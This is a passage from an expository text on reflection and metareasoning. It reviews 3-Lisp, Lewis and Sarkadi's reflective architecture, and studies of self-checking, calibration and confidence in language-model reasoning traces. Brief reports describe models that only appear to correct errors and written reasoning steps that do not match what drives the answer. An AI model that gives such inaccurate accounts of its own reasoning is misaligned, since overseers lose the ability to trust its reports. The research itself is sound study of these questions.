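The gain is 0.76 − 0.70 = 0.06. Subtracting the cost leaves a net value of 0.01, so the robot keeps searching. If the step cost 0.07, the net value would be −0.01 and the robot would stop searching and set off.

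A computation can also be valuable because it might reveal that the current favourite is worse than it looks. Suppose the best route seems to be worth 0.70 and another is worth 0.60. A closer look at the favourite is equally likely to raise its estimated value to 0.90 or lower it to 0.50. The estimate won't change on average, but if it falls to 0.50, the robot can switch to the other route. The expected value after looking is therefore 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75, a gain of 0.05. If the other route were worth only 0.40, the robot would keep its favourite either way. Looking would then gain nothing, since on this theory thinking is worthwhile only when it might change what one does.

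In this second case, the robot allows for the possibility that its own estimate is wrong, which looks a little like self-doubt, but its calculation uses only how far the estimate might move, how likely that is and how much effort it would take to find out. It ignores where the estimate came from and whether that was a good source. If the robot had got 0.70 from a map of the wrong city, it could follow the formula perfectly and set off in the wrong direction. Cara rejected "ten cents" because her reason for it was bad. A metareasoning system might also have reconsidered it, but because reconsidering took little effort and a mistake would have serious consequences. Such a system controls its thinking without assessing its reasons, much as a feeling of doubt does for Ben.

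Estimating the value of a step also takes time. In the first example the step was worth only 0.01, so if the time spent estimating lost the robot 0.02, it would have done better not to make the estimate. The robot could first work out whether estimating is worthwhile, but that computation would take time too. This is the regress that Arpaly and Schroeder found in deliberation.

Designers end the regress with a rule that the system simply follows. They may fix the rule in advance, for example by always using a quick estimate that looks only one step ahead. Such an estimate can undervalue steps that help only in combination. Suppose each step of deliberation lowers the payoff by 0.05, and the first step finds nothing on its own, but two steps together have a 50% chance of finding the perfect route, which adds 0.30. Taking both steps gives an expected net gain of 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.05, yet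 a robot that looks one step ahead calculates only a loss of 0.05 and stops deliberating. Alternatively, the system can learn from experience which kinds of thinking tend to be worthwhile.

People seem to face a similar choice. In *Deciding How To Decide*, Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015) review models of what they call meta-decisions, in which a low-effort default, such as a habit, competes with a more carefully computed answer. People can't always use careful computation to choose between the two, or the default would save no effort.

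### A program that can edit its own run

Unlike the robots above, which have summaries or records of their reasoning, a program written in 3-Lisp can directly inspect and change its own execution while it is running. The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith described 3-Lisp, a version of the programming language Lisp, in his 1982 doctoral thesis.

An interpreter is a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out. It must keep track of which expression it is working on, what value each name currently has and what remains to be done once it has the result. The program it runs usually has no access to this information. In 3-Lisp, a programmer can write a *reflective procedure*, which runs at the interpreter's level and receives all three items as ordinary data.

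For example, suppose a program that calculates prices is about to use a variable called *discount*, which has no value. An ordinary program would stop with an error. A reflective procedure placed just before that line could search the list of names and values, find no *discount*, add it with a value of zero and let the calculation continue. It could also abandon the calculation by discarding the description of what remains to be done.

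Smith called the relation between the description and the run *causal connection*. The run determines what the description contains, which keeps the description accurate, and changing the description changes the run. An ordinary log has only the first of these links, since a program's activity determines what goes into the log, but editing the log afterwards changes nothing else. Green's trace is also one-way, although the reflective critics can alter Green's later reasoning by rewriting the procedures that produce it.

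The interpreter is a program too, so a reflective procedure could itself be the subject of another one a level up. In principle, 3-Lisp has an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below, but the computer creates a level only when a program needs it. The regress is harmless because a lower level can proceed without first being checked by a higher one.

### Is this what people lack?

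People may misdescribe their own reasoning because their descriptions lack a causal connection to it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers guessed at why they had chosen the right-hand stockings, whereas a 3-Lisp program could have looked up the reason for its choice.

The connection in the other direction, from self-description to the mind, is stronger in people. On Moran's account, people often make up their minds in saying what they believe. A man who decides that he is the sort of person who keeps promises may keep more of them as a result. Even a false self-description can affect the mind, as with the student who blamed her dislike of a teacher on his accent and resolved to think better of him. But the effect isn't dependable, since the nervous flyer who concluded that flying is safe still gripped a stranger's hand.

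People have a weak causal connection between their thinking and their description of it. The description is often inaccurate, and changing it only sometimes changes the thinking. This probably explains much of why human reflection is unreliable, and a machine could do much better in this respect.

Causal connection doesn't explain what reflection is, however. A 3-Lisp program that answered "ten cents" could have a perfect description of the steps that led there, but nothing in the description would mark splitting $1.10 into a dollar and ten cents as a bad reason for the answer. The program would need a standard for judging its steps, which causal connection doesn't supply. Worthwhile reflection doesn't always require such close access, either. The exhausted doctor can usefully ask a colleague to check a dose even though she can't inspect or edit the process that might be misplacing the decimal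 point.

### Putting the agent in context

In *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, Peter Lewis and Stefan Sarkadi treat procedural reflection of Smith's kind as too limited. They argue that an agent can use it to choose a strategy for deliberating by manipulating symbols, without forming any general model of itself or its situation. They want reflection to supply context, which might include social norms, other people's needs and the agent's own longer-term goals.

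One example is Amazon's automated recruiting tool, which learned from past hiring decisions and discriminated by gender for technical jobs. Another is a voice assistant that suggested a life-threatening activity to a child. A human recruiter or babysitter might have had the same idea, but would probably have thought about the consequences before acting on it.

Lewis and Sarkadi sketch an architecture that adds a reflective layer to a standard learning agent, and arrange its abilities in four tiers. An agent in the lowest tier has models of itself and others. It uses them to simulate what a proposed action would do, and can block the action before it happens. The second tier adds the ability to learn and correct these models from experience. The third adds the ability to propose several ways forward instead of one best answer. An agent in the highest tier can also express what it has learned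 in new forms, which might allow it to notice inconsistencies it had missed. Information travels around the architecture in eight loops, which designers could combine. For instance, Lewis and Sarkadi suggest that an agent might become curious if it both learned concepts from experience and checked its progress towards its current goals.

In some of these loops, the agent reasons about its own reasoning, such as by considering whether it is stuck, or by examining how it is learning a task and whether it could learn differently. But the loop that blocks harmful actions is mostly first-order. To stop the voice assistant's suggestion, a system has to work out what would happen to the child, but it doesn't have to consider how it produced the suggestion. That loop could make the system much safer without making it reflective in Cara's sense. The recruiting tool is a better case for reflection,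 because the fault was in the source of its judgments. Each rejection could have looked reasonable on its own, so to find the fault, someone would have had to ask what the tool had learned from those past decisions.

The architecture is a proposal, and Lewis and Sarkadi list several things that researchers would have to develop before anyone could build it, including ways for an agent operating in a complex environment to learn models that both people and machines can interpret. Their April 2023 paper describes reflection as missing from mainstream AI, a judgment that looks less secure now that language models routinely write out checks of their own work.

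*How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) describes a program that reflects on its reasoning using its ordinary lookup operation, without a separate reflective layer. The operation receives a record of the program's reasoning and returns answers about it, so the program can answer questions about its own choice of method just as it answers questions about bats and balls. To judge whether the method was good, it would also need to know something about good and bad methods.

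## Self-checking in the written reasoning of language models

Singh had to write Green's reflective critics by hand. Recent language models seem to check their work without anyone having programmed them to. They write sentences such as "wait, let me check that" in the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. A model can write such a sentence without checking anything, and researchers have tried to find out how often actual checking accompanies these sentences.

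### How a model produces a trace

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing your memory every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You could still solve a long problem by leaving yourself intermediate results. If Sₖ is the text so far and M is the model, then

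Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ + M(Sₖ),

where the plus sign means adding the new token to the end. The model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so a longer trace allows more computation in total. It can recompute its internal activity for earlier words, or keep it in a cache, but the text already determines what that activity is.

Developers then use reinforcement learning to make useful traces more likely. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero by rewarding accurate answers in the right format. The training method compares several responses to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight traces and two end in the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so the two right traces are 0.75 above average and the other six are 0.25 below. After some rescaling, training makes every token in the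 right traces more likely and every token in the others less likely. A "wait" in a right trace therefore gets as much credit as the decisive step, even if it contributed nothing. Over many questions, checks that help should appear more often in right traces and so become more common, but harmless filler can persist too.

Writing a reasoning trace has some features of slow analytic thought. It proceeds in stages, later steps use earlier results, and the model can write "suppose x is 3" and work out what follows. But Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing partly by its dependence on a small working memory, and writing a trace doesn't depend on one, because a trace can run to thousands of words that all remain available. The model also produces "wait" by the same token-by-token procedure as everything else, so there is no obvious switch from an automatic mechanism to a controlled one.

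### Where "wait" comes from

DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" during R1-Zero's training, when the model began to reconsider what it had written. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training had created this behaviour. They gave 500 mathematics questions to the base model DeepSeek had started from, and it already wrote "Aha" and "wait". In a response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." and then gave a correct formula. Reinforcement learning made such passages more frequent but didn't create them. The base model presumably learned them from text written by people.

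R1-Zero's responses also grew longer during training, which many took as a sign of growing reflection. Liu and colleagues found that part of this growth came from the training method, which encouraged long wrong answers by dividing the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. Each token in a 2,000-token wrong answer received half the penalty of a token in a 1,000-token one.

They then sampled 100 responses from R1-Zero to each of a set of questions. On nearly half of the questions, responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it. The reflection may still have helped, since the model may write "wait" mostly when it is already likely to get the answer wrong. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce R1's training in which the model corrected itself without writing phrases like "wait, wait". Counting phrases is therefore a poor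 way to measure checking, and the better experiments look at how checking affects the answer.

### How often a check changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find every place where a trace reached a possible answer, and counted everything after the first one as reflection. People who reviewed a sample judged 94% of that model's findings correct.

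Over 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

However, most first answers were right, and a check on a right answer should confirm it. Kang and colleagues' definition also leaves out any mistake that a model catches before it reaches an answer. If Ben notices a wrong sign in the second line of his algebra, he has checked his work just as much as if he had noticed it at the end.

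Whether checking pays depends on how often it repairs wrong answers, how often it spoils right ones, and how many answers were right to begin with. *REIN* (2026) describes a system trained to reflect on a draft and to withhold an answer it can't support. It repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). If a is the initial accuracy, r the repair rate and s the spoiling rate, then

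gain = (1 − a) × r − a × s.

Here the initial accuracy, a, is about 0.77, so the gain is 0.23 × 0.110 − 0.77 × 0.009, or a little under two percentage points. If 95% of the drafts had been right and the two rates had stayed the same, checking would have lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points. Checking breaks even at an initial accuracy of about 92%. Checking every draft could therefore lower accuracy even if a system corrects a far larger share of its wrong drafts than it spoils of its right ones.

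Later checks may also be worse than early ones. *FoE* (2026) reports that after a model's first solution, its reflections become rarer, shallower and less complete. When the researchers inserted prompts pointing out errors at this stage, the models mostly refused to correct them or only appeared to.

### Checking an answer or starting again

Trying a question again can improve the answer even without reflection on the first attempt. To control for this, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, had five models either reconsider an earlier answer or answer the question again without seeing the earlier one. They did this ten times on each of three tasks.

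On a mathematics task with four options, reconsidering was no better than starting afresh for four models and slightly worse for Claude 3.5 (80.9% against 82.9%). Reconsidering made all five models worse at guessing a film reviewer's rating from the text of the review. On questions about the timing of events, Claude 3.5 scored 54.8% when it reconsidered and 53.0% when it started afresh, a small but statistically significant gain, although Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly on any task. The newer GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on its second pass at the mathematics task than on its first. People improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on that task, but they were not tested on starting afresh, so some of their gain may have come from having a second try.

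Failing to notice mistakes was only part of the problem. Often a model could tell that an answer was wrong, or had been told so, and still couldn't correct it. On the mathematics task, the models revised wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues told the models whether their answers were right or wrong. The questions had four options, so guessing among the other three would correct 33.3% of wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% and Claude 3.5 corrected 37.2%, but Llama 3.1 corrected only 16.8%.

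Thinkers with limited powers can learn by working on information they already have. Ben's equation contains no information that wasn't already in the puzzle, yet he knows the price of the ball only once he has solved it. The people in the experiment also improved without outside information. Tao and colleagues conclude that a model can't reduce its uncertainty by rereading its own answer, because the answer contains no new information about the problem. The same argument would wrongly imply that neither Ben nor the people in the experiment could have made progress.

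The experiment also differs from a model checking its own trace, because the instructions presented the earlier answer as another annotator's, asked the model to agree or disagree, and supplied a short explanation instead of the full working. When Tao and colleagues asked models to change a film rating only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less and did less harm.

Repeating the process doesn't seem to help. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked three small models to improve their own answers ten times in a row. The amount they changed fell by 55% between the early and late rounds, with no systematic gain in accuracy. After a single outside check, the models changed their answers more again, though this doesn't show that the answers improved. The models were also older and weren't trained to write long traces.

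### Removing and corrupting checks

If checks matter, removing them should lower accuracy. Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop the model Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached a possible answer. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the traces became 29.9% shorter. Early stopping left 19.1% of answers wrong, and the text after that point had, on balance, been correcting about a fifth of these (3.8 out of 19.1). Checking looks more useful by this measure than by the 2% figure, although the detector may sometimes have stopped the model too soon.

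Training a model on reasoning that includes checks can improve its first answers more than its ability to correct them. Kang and colleagues trained two models on reasoning traces cut off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of training text equal. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later reflection. Including more examples of successful self-correction didn't make the models better at correcting themselves. Practice at checking, or just exposure to several routes to an answer, seems to have improved the initial reasoning.

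In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested which steps in a model's written reasoning its answer depended on. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how much this changed the model's probability of giving its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps also altered, then averaged the sizes of the two effects.

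For example, suppose a trace contains a calculation followed by a check. If the calculation is intact, altering the check lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94, an effect of 0.01. If the calculation is altered, altering the check as well lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.20, an effect of 0.40. The check's score is the average of the two effects, 0.205. Most of that score comes from the case where the calculation was altered, because the check made little difference when the calculation was intact.

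Many steps did neither. In the large model Kimi-K2.6, about 35% of the steps on one set of mathematics problems scored 0.005 or less, and in Qwen3.6-35B nearly 60% did. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check. Models could also do without many of these steps. After training on traces with half of the steps removed, a smaller model used 488 tokens per problem instead of 732 and still got 88% right.

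A weakness of this method is that a text with altered numbers contradicts itself in ways the model's own writing rarely would, and it isn't obvious which part a good reasoner should trust. Still, a check isn't working if it has no effect even when the earlier steps are wrong.

### Traces that help without making sense

A trace might improve an answer even if its words don't mean what they seem to mean. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes. Some learned from the solutions alone, while others also learned from a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored each maze. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the records, pairing each maze with the record of a different one.

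The models trained without traces solved 10.0% of new mazes, those trained on correct traces 79.9%, and those trained on shuffled traces 83.3%. On some unfamiliar kinds of maze, the shuffled traces gave a much larger advantage. Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of one model trained on correct traces from 40.8% to 63.7%, while the share of its right answers that followed a valid trace fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

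This is good evidence that a trace can help without describing how a model solved the problem. Perhaps writing in a consistent format lets the model do extra computation. But these were mostly small models that had never learned English, and their traces contained no self-checks. The experiment therefore shows only that a larger model could write "wait, that's wrong" without having checked its work.

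Readers can't easily tell which reasoning traces are useful. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four models on different kinds of trace. Three of the models were most accurate when trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, but the 100 people who rated the traces found R1's the hardest to follow.

### Whether the words match the computation

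Levy and colleagues argue that even when a model depends on its reasoning trace, it might not use the words with the meaning we read in them. They give the example of a program that calculates the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, using the earlier numbers to find each new one. Another program could add ten to every number it writes, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract ten when it reads one. Both would reach the right result, but someone who read the second program's numbers literally would misunderstand every step. Similarly, a model might use "I need to reconsider" to encode some other information.

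A model that learned from human text may use words in roughly the way people do, though this is not an established finding. In human writing, "I need to reconsider" tends to be followed by reconsidering, and the model learned from that pattern.

Zhao and colleagues found more direct evidence inside the network. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity during steps that affected its answer and its activity during decorative steps, which did not. Adding this difference to the activity during a step could make the model use a step it would otherwise have ignored, and subtracting it could make the model disregard a step. In some cases, adding it led the model to follow a check it had previously ignored and correct an earlier error.

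So a model can use a written check in one case and not use the same sentence in another, depending partly on something that a reader can't see in the text. This doesn't tell us what the network computes when a check works. It might represent an earlier line as *mistaken*, or just give more weight to the newer number. People can also describe their reasoning inaccurately, as in Wason and Evans's card experiments, so a mismatch between words and process wouldn't by itself show that a model isn't reasoning.

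### Telling a model to monitor itself

Some researchers try to improve self-checking by instructing models to do it. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) followed a theory from educational psychology and told two models to plan their work, monitor it as they went and evaluate the result.

The instructions lowered Llama-3-8B's score on school mathematics problems to 69.6%, from 80.7% with a plain request for the answer. Qwen3-8B, which already writes traces by default, scored about the same either way. Its recovery from errors was more encouraging. In a sample of responses that people examined, Qwen improved its answer after 12 of 24 errors with the new instructions, compared with 7 of 43 under all the other prompts combined. But 20 of those 43 errors occurred when the model was simply asked for an answer. When asked to reason step by step, it recovered from 3 of 12. That is still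 a lower rate than with the new instructions, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

A fair test would compare planning, monitoring and evaluation with plain reasoning of the same length, but Elenjical and colleagues didn't do this. They also limited every response to 2,048 tokens. On difficult competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 5.9% with the new instructions and 4.9% when told to reason step by step. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the same model solved 82.1% of the problems from one year of that competition, using about 19,000 tokens per problem. The problem sets differ, but the token limit must account for most of the gap, and it makes the one-point advantage hard to interpret. Tao and colleagues came closer to a fair test by comparing looking back with a fresh attempt, and they found almost no benefit from looking back.

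*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers often call any simple revision of a model's output "metacognition". A model told to write a section headed "monitoring" will produce one, but that section may not control anything the model does.

### Reflection, or more text about the problem

On a functional definition, a model reflects if it examines its own earlier text, finds fault with it and revises it. Models can do each of these. They revise wrong answers more often than right ones and sometimes correct them. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), researchers planted a single error in a series of arithmetic or algebra steps and asked a small model to find the first wrong step, which it often did. Dismissing this because the model works by predicting text would be unfair, since a correction produced that way can still be a correction.

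*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) defends the opposing view, that the model is continuing a text about a problem and self-talk is part of the style. This view fits the base model's "Aha", the many reflections that change nothing, and the checks that a model writes and then ignores. It is harder to reconcile with cases in which a check leads the model to correct a wrong answer.

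Both readings are probably right about some sentences. To test which is right for a given model, researchers could take traces the model wrote, some with an error at a known step and some without, and let it continue them. If the model is checking, it should object more often when there is an error, and its objections should point to the faulty step. Its final answer should depend on the objection, and it should do better than if it had used the same number of tokens on a fresh attempt. Blocking the internal activity that distinguishes faulty steps from sound ones should stop it from correcting itself but leave it able to solve new problems. If "wait" is a matter of style, it should appear wherever such texts usually have it, with or without an error, and blocking that activity should not affect the answers.

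A model that passed would be checking its work, but perhaps only as Ben does. "Wait, the total would be $1.20" is a thought about prices, even if it leads the model to reject its previous line. Cara also asked what had made the wrong answer tempting. To test whether a model can benefit from asking this, researchers could have it diagnose its mistake and then give it a new puzzle with the same trap. If the diagnosis helped it avoid the trap more than the corrected solution alone did, the model would have learned something from thinking about its reasoning that it hadn't learned from solving the first puzzle.

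## How well language models monitor, control and report their own reasoning

The word "wait" in a reasoning trace is only indirect evidence that a model monitors its own reasoning. Researchers have also tested whether models are less confident when they are wrong, whether they respond differently when their confidence is low, and whether they can describe their own internal states. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the others.

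### Measuring confidence apart from ability

Suppose a model answers 84% of a set of questions correctly and reports 84% confidence every time. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is well *calibrated*. But nobody could use its confidence to pick out the wrong answers. That requires *metacognitive sensitivity*, meaning higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones.

A common measure of sensitivity, the type-2 AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of metacognition in language models that this score also depends on how good the model is at the task. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate sensitivity from task performance.

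Suppose the task is to say whether statements are true. The model's ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true statements that it calls true and F is the share of false statements that it calls true. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If H is 84% and F is 16%, then d′ is about 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0.

Meta-d′ puts confidence on the same scale as d′. It is the d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the model used all the information behind its answers to rate its confidence. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the model's metacognitive efficiency.

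For example, suppose models A and B both have a d′ of 2.0, which means they answer about 84% of the questions correctly. Model A has a meta-d′ of 2.0, so its ratio is 2.0 / 2.0 = 1.0. Model B has a meta-d′ of 1.2, so its ratio is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6. Model B's confidence is only as informative as we would expect from a model with perfect self-monitoring that got about 73% right. The ratio can also exceed 1, for instance if a model generates new evidence after answering and adjusts its confidence.

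Results depend heavily on how researchers measure confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication*, distinguish explicit confidence, which a model states in words or numbers, from implicit confidence, which researchers calculate from the probabilities of its possible outputs. Liu and colleagues cite one study that found ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 with stated confidence, and another that found about 0.85 to 1.05 with output probabilities. The studies used different models, so the method may not explain the whole gap. Stated confidence is also a crude measure, since more than 75% of the ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three values.

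High accuracy can also make a model's self-knowledge look better than it is. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no replies matched its performance on 91% of the questions, more than for any other model. But it got 93% of the questions right and claimed to know 96% of the answers, and always saying yes would have matched on 93%. The published figures imply that it said yes to about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated the two groups much more clearly, saying yes to about 84% of the questions it got right and 53% of those it got wrong.

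Park and colleagues then trained several small models, rewarding them both for answering correctly and for judging correctly whether they could. One separated known from unknown answers slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it got only 51% of the questions right. This is good evidence that a model can improve at judging its answers without becoming nearly as knowledgeable as a larger one.

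### When longer reasoning makes self-assessment worse

In *A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, Sha, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments on 17 models from five series to test whether models that reason better also assess themselves better. Larger models reasoned better but weren't reliably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In some series, the smallest models were the best at this.

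Sha and colleagues attribute the problem to the larger models' long, deterministic reasoning traces, which raised accuracy but impaired self-evaluation. When the researchers trained small models on these traces, a method called distillation, the small models acquired the same impairment.

A long derivation may make its conclusion look certain even when an early step is wrong. Suppose a model has to rearrange a string of digits in several stages and drops a digit in the second. It could carry out every later stage correctly on the faulty string, and the final answer would look as well supported as a right one.

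If reflection were ordinary slow thinking about oneself, judging one's own answers would draw on the same ability as producing them, and we would normally expect training or techniques that improve one to improve the other. In these experiments, longer reasoning improved one and harmed the other, which is the kind of separation the separate-level view predicts.

But a single process could also produce this pattern. Someone who spends a week writing a case for a new bypass may end up with better arguments and a worse sense of whether the bypass is a good idea, but this wouldn't show that arguing and judging are separate faculties. Careful reasoning may also remove the obvious mistakes and leave the subtle ones. A model's confidence might then separate right from wrong answers less well, even if the model could still spot any particular mistake as well as before.

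The tasks are a further limitation. Liu and colleagues point out that Sha's team tested only digit manipulation, where a trace can be long and mechanical. Other studies give a more mixed picture:

- *Domain-level metacognitive monitoring in frontier LLMs* (2026) tested 33 models on 1,500 exam questions. Confidence was most informative for applied and professional knowledge, with an average AUROC of 0.742, and least informative for formal reasoning and natural science. That fits Sha's result, although these subjects differ in many ways besides the amount of reasoning they need.
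- *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.876, and confidence still predicted correctness after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. It fell when information was missing but not when the evidence conflicted. In people, by contrast, conflict seems to be an important source of doubt.
- *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) cites work in which asking models to think step by step improved their calibration. This is compatible with Sha's finding, because a model's average confidence can move closer to its accuracy while its confidence in individual answers becomes less informative.
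- *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* finds that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in overconfidence. Partial or outdated memories caused more of it than either complete ignorance or reasoning from supplied evidence.

Liu and colleagues also report that most studies find better metacognition in larger models, though they mainly compared very small models with very large ones. Several kinds of evidence show that a model's accuracy can differ from how well it assesses itself. There is good evidence that long reasoning itself worsens self-assessment on one kind of task, but this needs testing on others.

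### Knowing oneself or knowing what is hard

A model's confidence can predict its accuracy even if the model isn't monitoring itself. If it gives low confidence ratings to questions about medieval bishops because the topic is obscure, those ratings will predict other models' accuracy as well as its own.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tested whether a model's confidence reflects its own particular strengths and weaknesses. On factual questions, the models rated the same questions as hard, and once the researchers accounted for this agreement, no pattern specific to individual models remained. In mathematics, models trained to reason appeared to have self-knowledge because they worked out the answers when asked for their confidence.

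The paper treats this as computation rather than introspection, and calls the finding disappointing. The finding counts against the idea that these models have a general sense of their own abilities, but solving a problem is a good way to find out whether you can solve it. Someone who wonders whether they can multiply 13 by 16 in their head will probably just try. Similarly, Moran holds that people find out what they believe about the weather by thinking about the weather.

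### Acting on doubt

Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) adapts opt-out tests used with animals to language models. The method doesn't rely on what models say about their confidence. (Rakefet Ackerman, who studied when people stop thinking about a problem, is a different researcher.)

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate. Most models' choices depended partly on how uncertain they had been when they answered the same question earlier, or on whether they had got it right. This held after Ackerman controlled for surface features that make a question look hard, though he couldn't entirely rule out their influence. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same project, adds that models differ in how much doubt they need before they delegate. A model could therefore have a good confidence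 signal and still delegate too rarely.

In the Second Chance Game, a model learns that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, but it can't see that answer. To do well, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. Several models' performance was difficult to explain unless they could anticipate their own answers. This comes closer than most experiments to Cara's rejection of "ten cents", because the model has to treat an answer as one that it would be inclined to give. But the model already knows that the answer was wrong, so it doesn't need to find any fault in its reasons.

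Ackerman found that these abilities are real but limited and dependent on context. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* supports part of this conclusion with evidence that internal confidence signals influence whether models decline to answer. It leaves open whether the same signals lead a model to find and correct errors during long reasoning.

### Confidence and effort

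A model that monitors itself well would also think longer when it had reason to doubt itself. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine models and 100 problems. Before solving each problem, a model rated how likely it was to know the answer, and afterwards how likely its answer was to be right. Accuracy generally rose with both ratings, but low confidence did not consistently lead to more reasoning in any model.

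The title overstates the result somewhat. Claude models often reasoned less when they were confident, which is sensible, but several other models reasoned more. Each comparison used only about 30 high-confidence and 30 low-confidence problems per model, so a weak tendency would be easy to miss. A rating that a model gave after answering can't have guided its reasoning, although it might reflect doubts that arose along the way.

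Cao and colleagues then built a program to act on the ratings. It worked like this:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its chances, solved the problem, rated its answer and explained the rating.
2. A simple classifier, trained on the 100 earlier problems, used the two ratings to decide whether to accept the answer.
3. If it rejected the answer, the model tried again. It could see its previous answers and its doubts about them, but not its earlier reasoning, which might have drawn it back to the same mistake.
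4. If there were several attempts, another call to a model chose between them without seeing the confidence ratings.

Accuracy on 1,859 difficult questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, and the average cost per question rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Extra attempts alone could account for much of this gain, since combining four attempts at every question gave 53.7%. But that cost $1.42 per question, so the ratings apparently helped direct effort to where it was useful. Adding "Wait" to the model's reasoning to make it continue gave only 51.5%.

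Cao and colleagues hid the ratings at the last stage because confidence varied little between attempts at the same problem and didn't reliably identify the best one. So the model's confidence seems to be a better guide to which problems are hard than to which attempts are good. Cara needed to know whether a particular attempt was good, because she had to decide whether to trust its answer.

In Nelson and Narens's terms, the model did the monitoring and an outside program did the control. *MetaCtrl* (2026) similarly trains a separate controller to decide whether a model's reasoning should continue, change direction or stop. The combined system has a full loop of monitoring and control, even if the model alone doesn't.

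Models do vary their effort without such help. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the smaller "student" models that learn from their traces. It found that the original models put more effort into problems that humans find harder, with a correlation of 0.64. The students mostly copied the length of the traces, and their effort did not follow this pattern.

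Even the original models' pattern needn't involve monitoring. Dividing a six-digit number takes longer than dividing a three-digit one, whether or not anyone notices that it is harder. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that traces leading to wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those leading to right ones. The extra length could be a sensible response to difficulty, or the model could have gone off track and failed to detect when to stop.

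*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that DeepSeek-R1 couldn't control the length of its own reasoning, even though each problem had a length at which the model did best. Liu and colleagues report that it couldn't detect the length either. But other researchers have found that smaller models distilled from R1 contain reliable information about how far their reasoning has progressed. A model may therefore contain a signal that it can't put into words or use to decide when to stop. R1 dates from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

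### Planting a thought and asking about it

To test whether a model can describe its internal states, researchers need to know what those states are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore added a known state to the model himself. He recorded a model's internal activity when he asked it about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference was a pattern that roughly represented dust. He then added this pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation and asked whether it detected an "injected thought".

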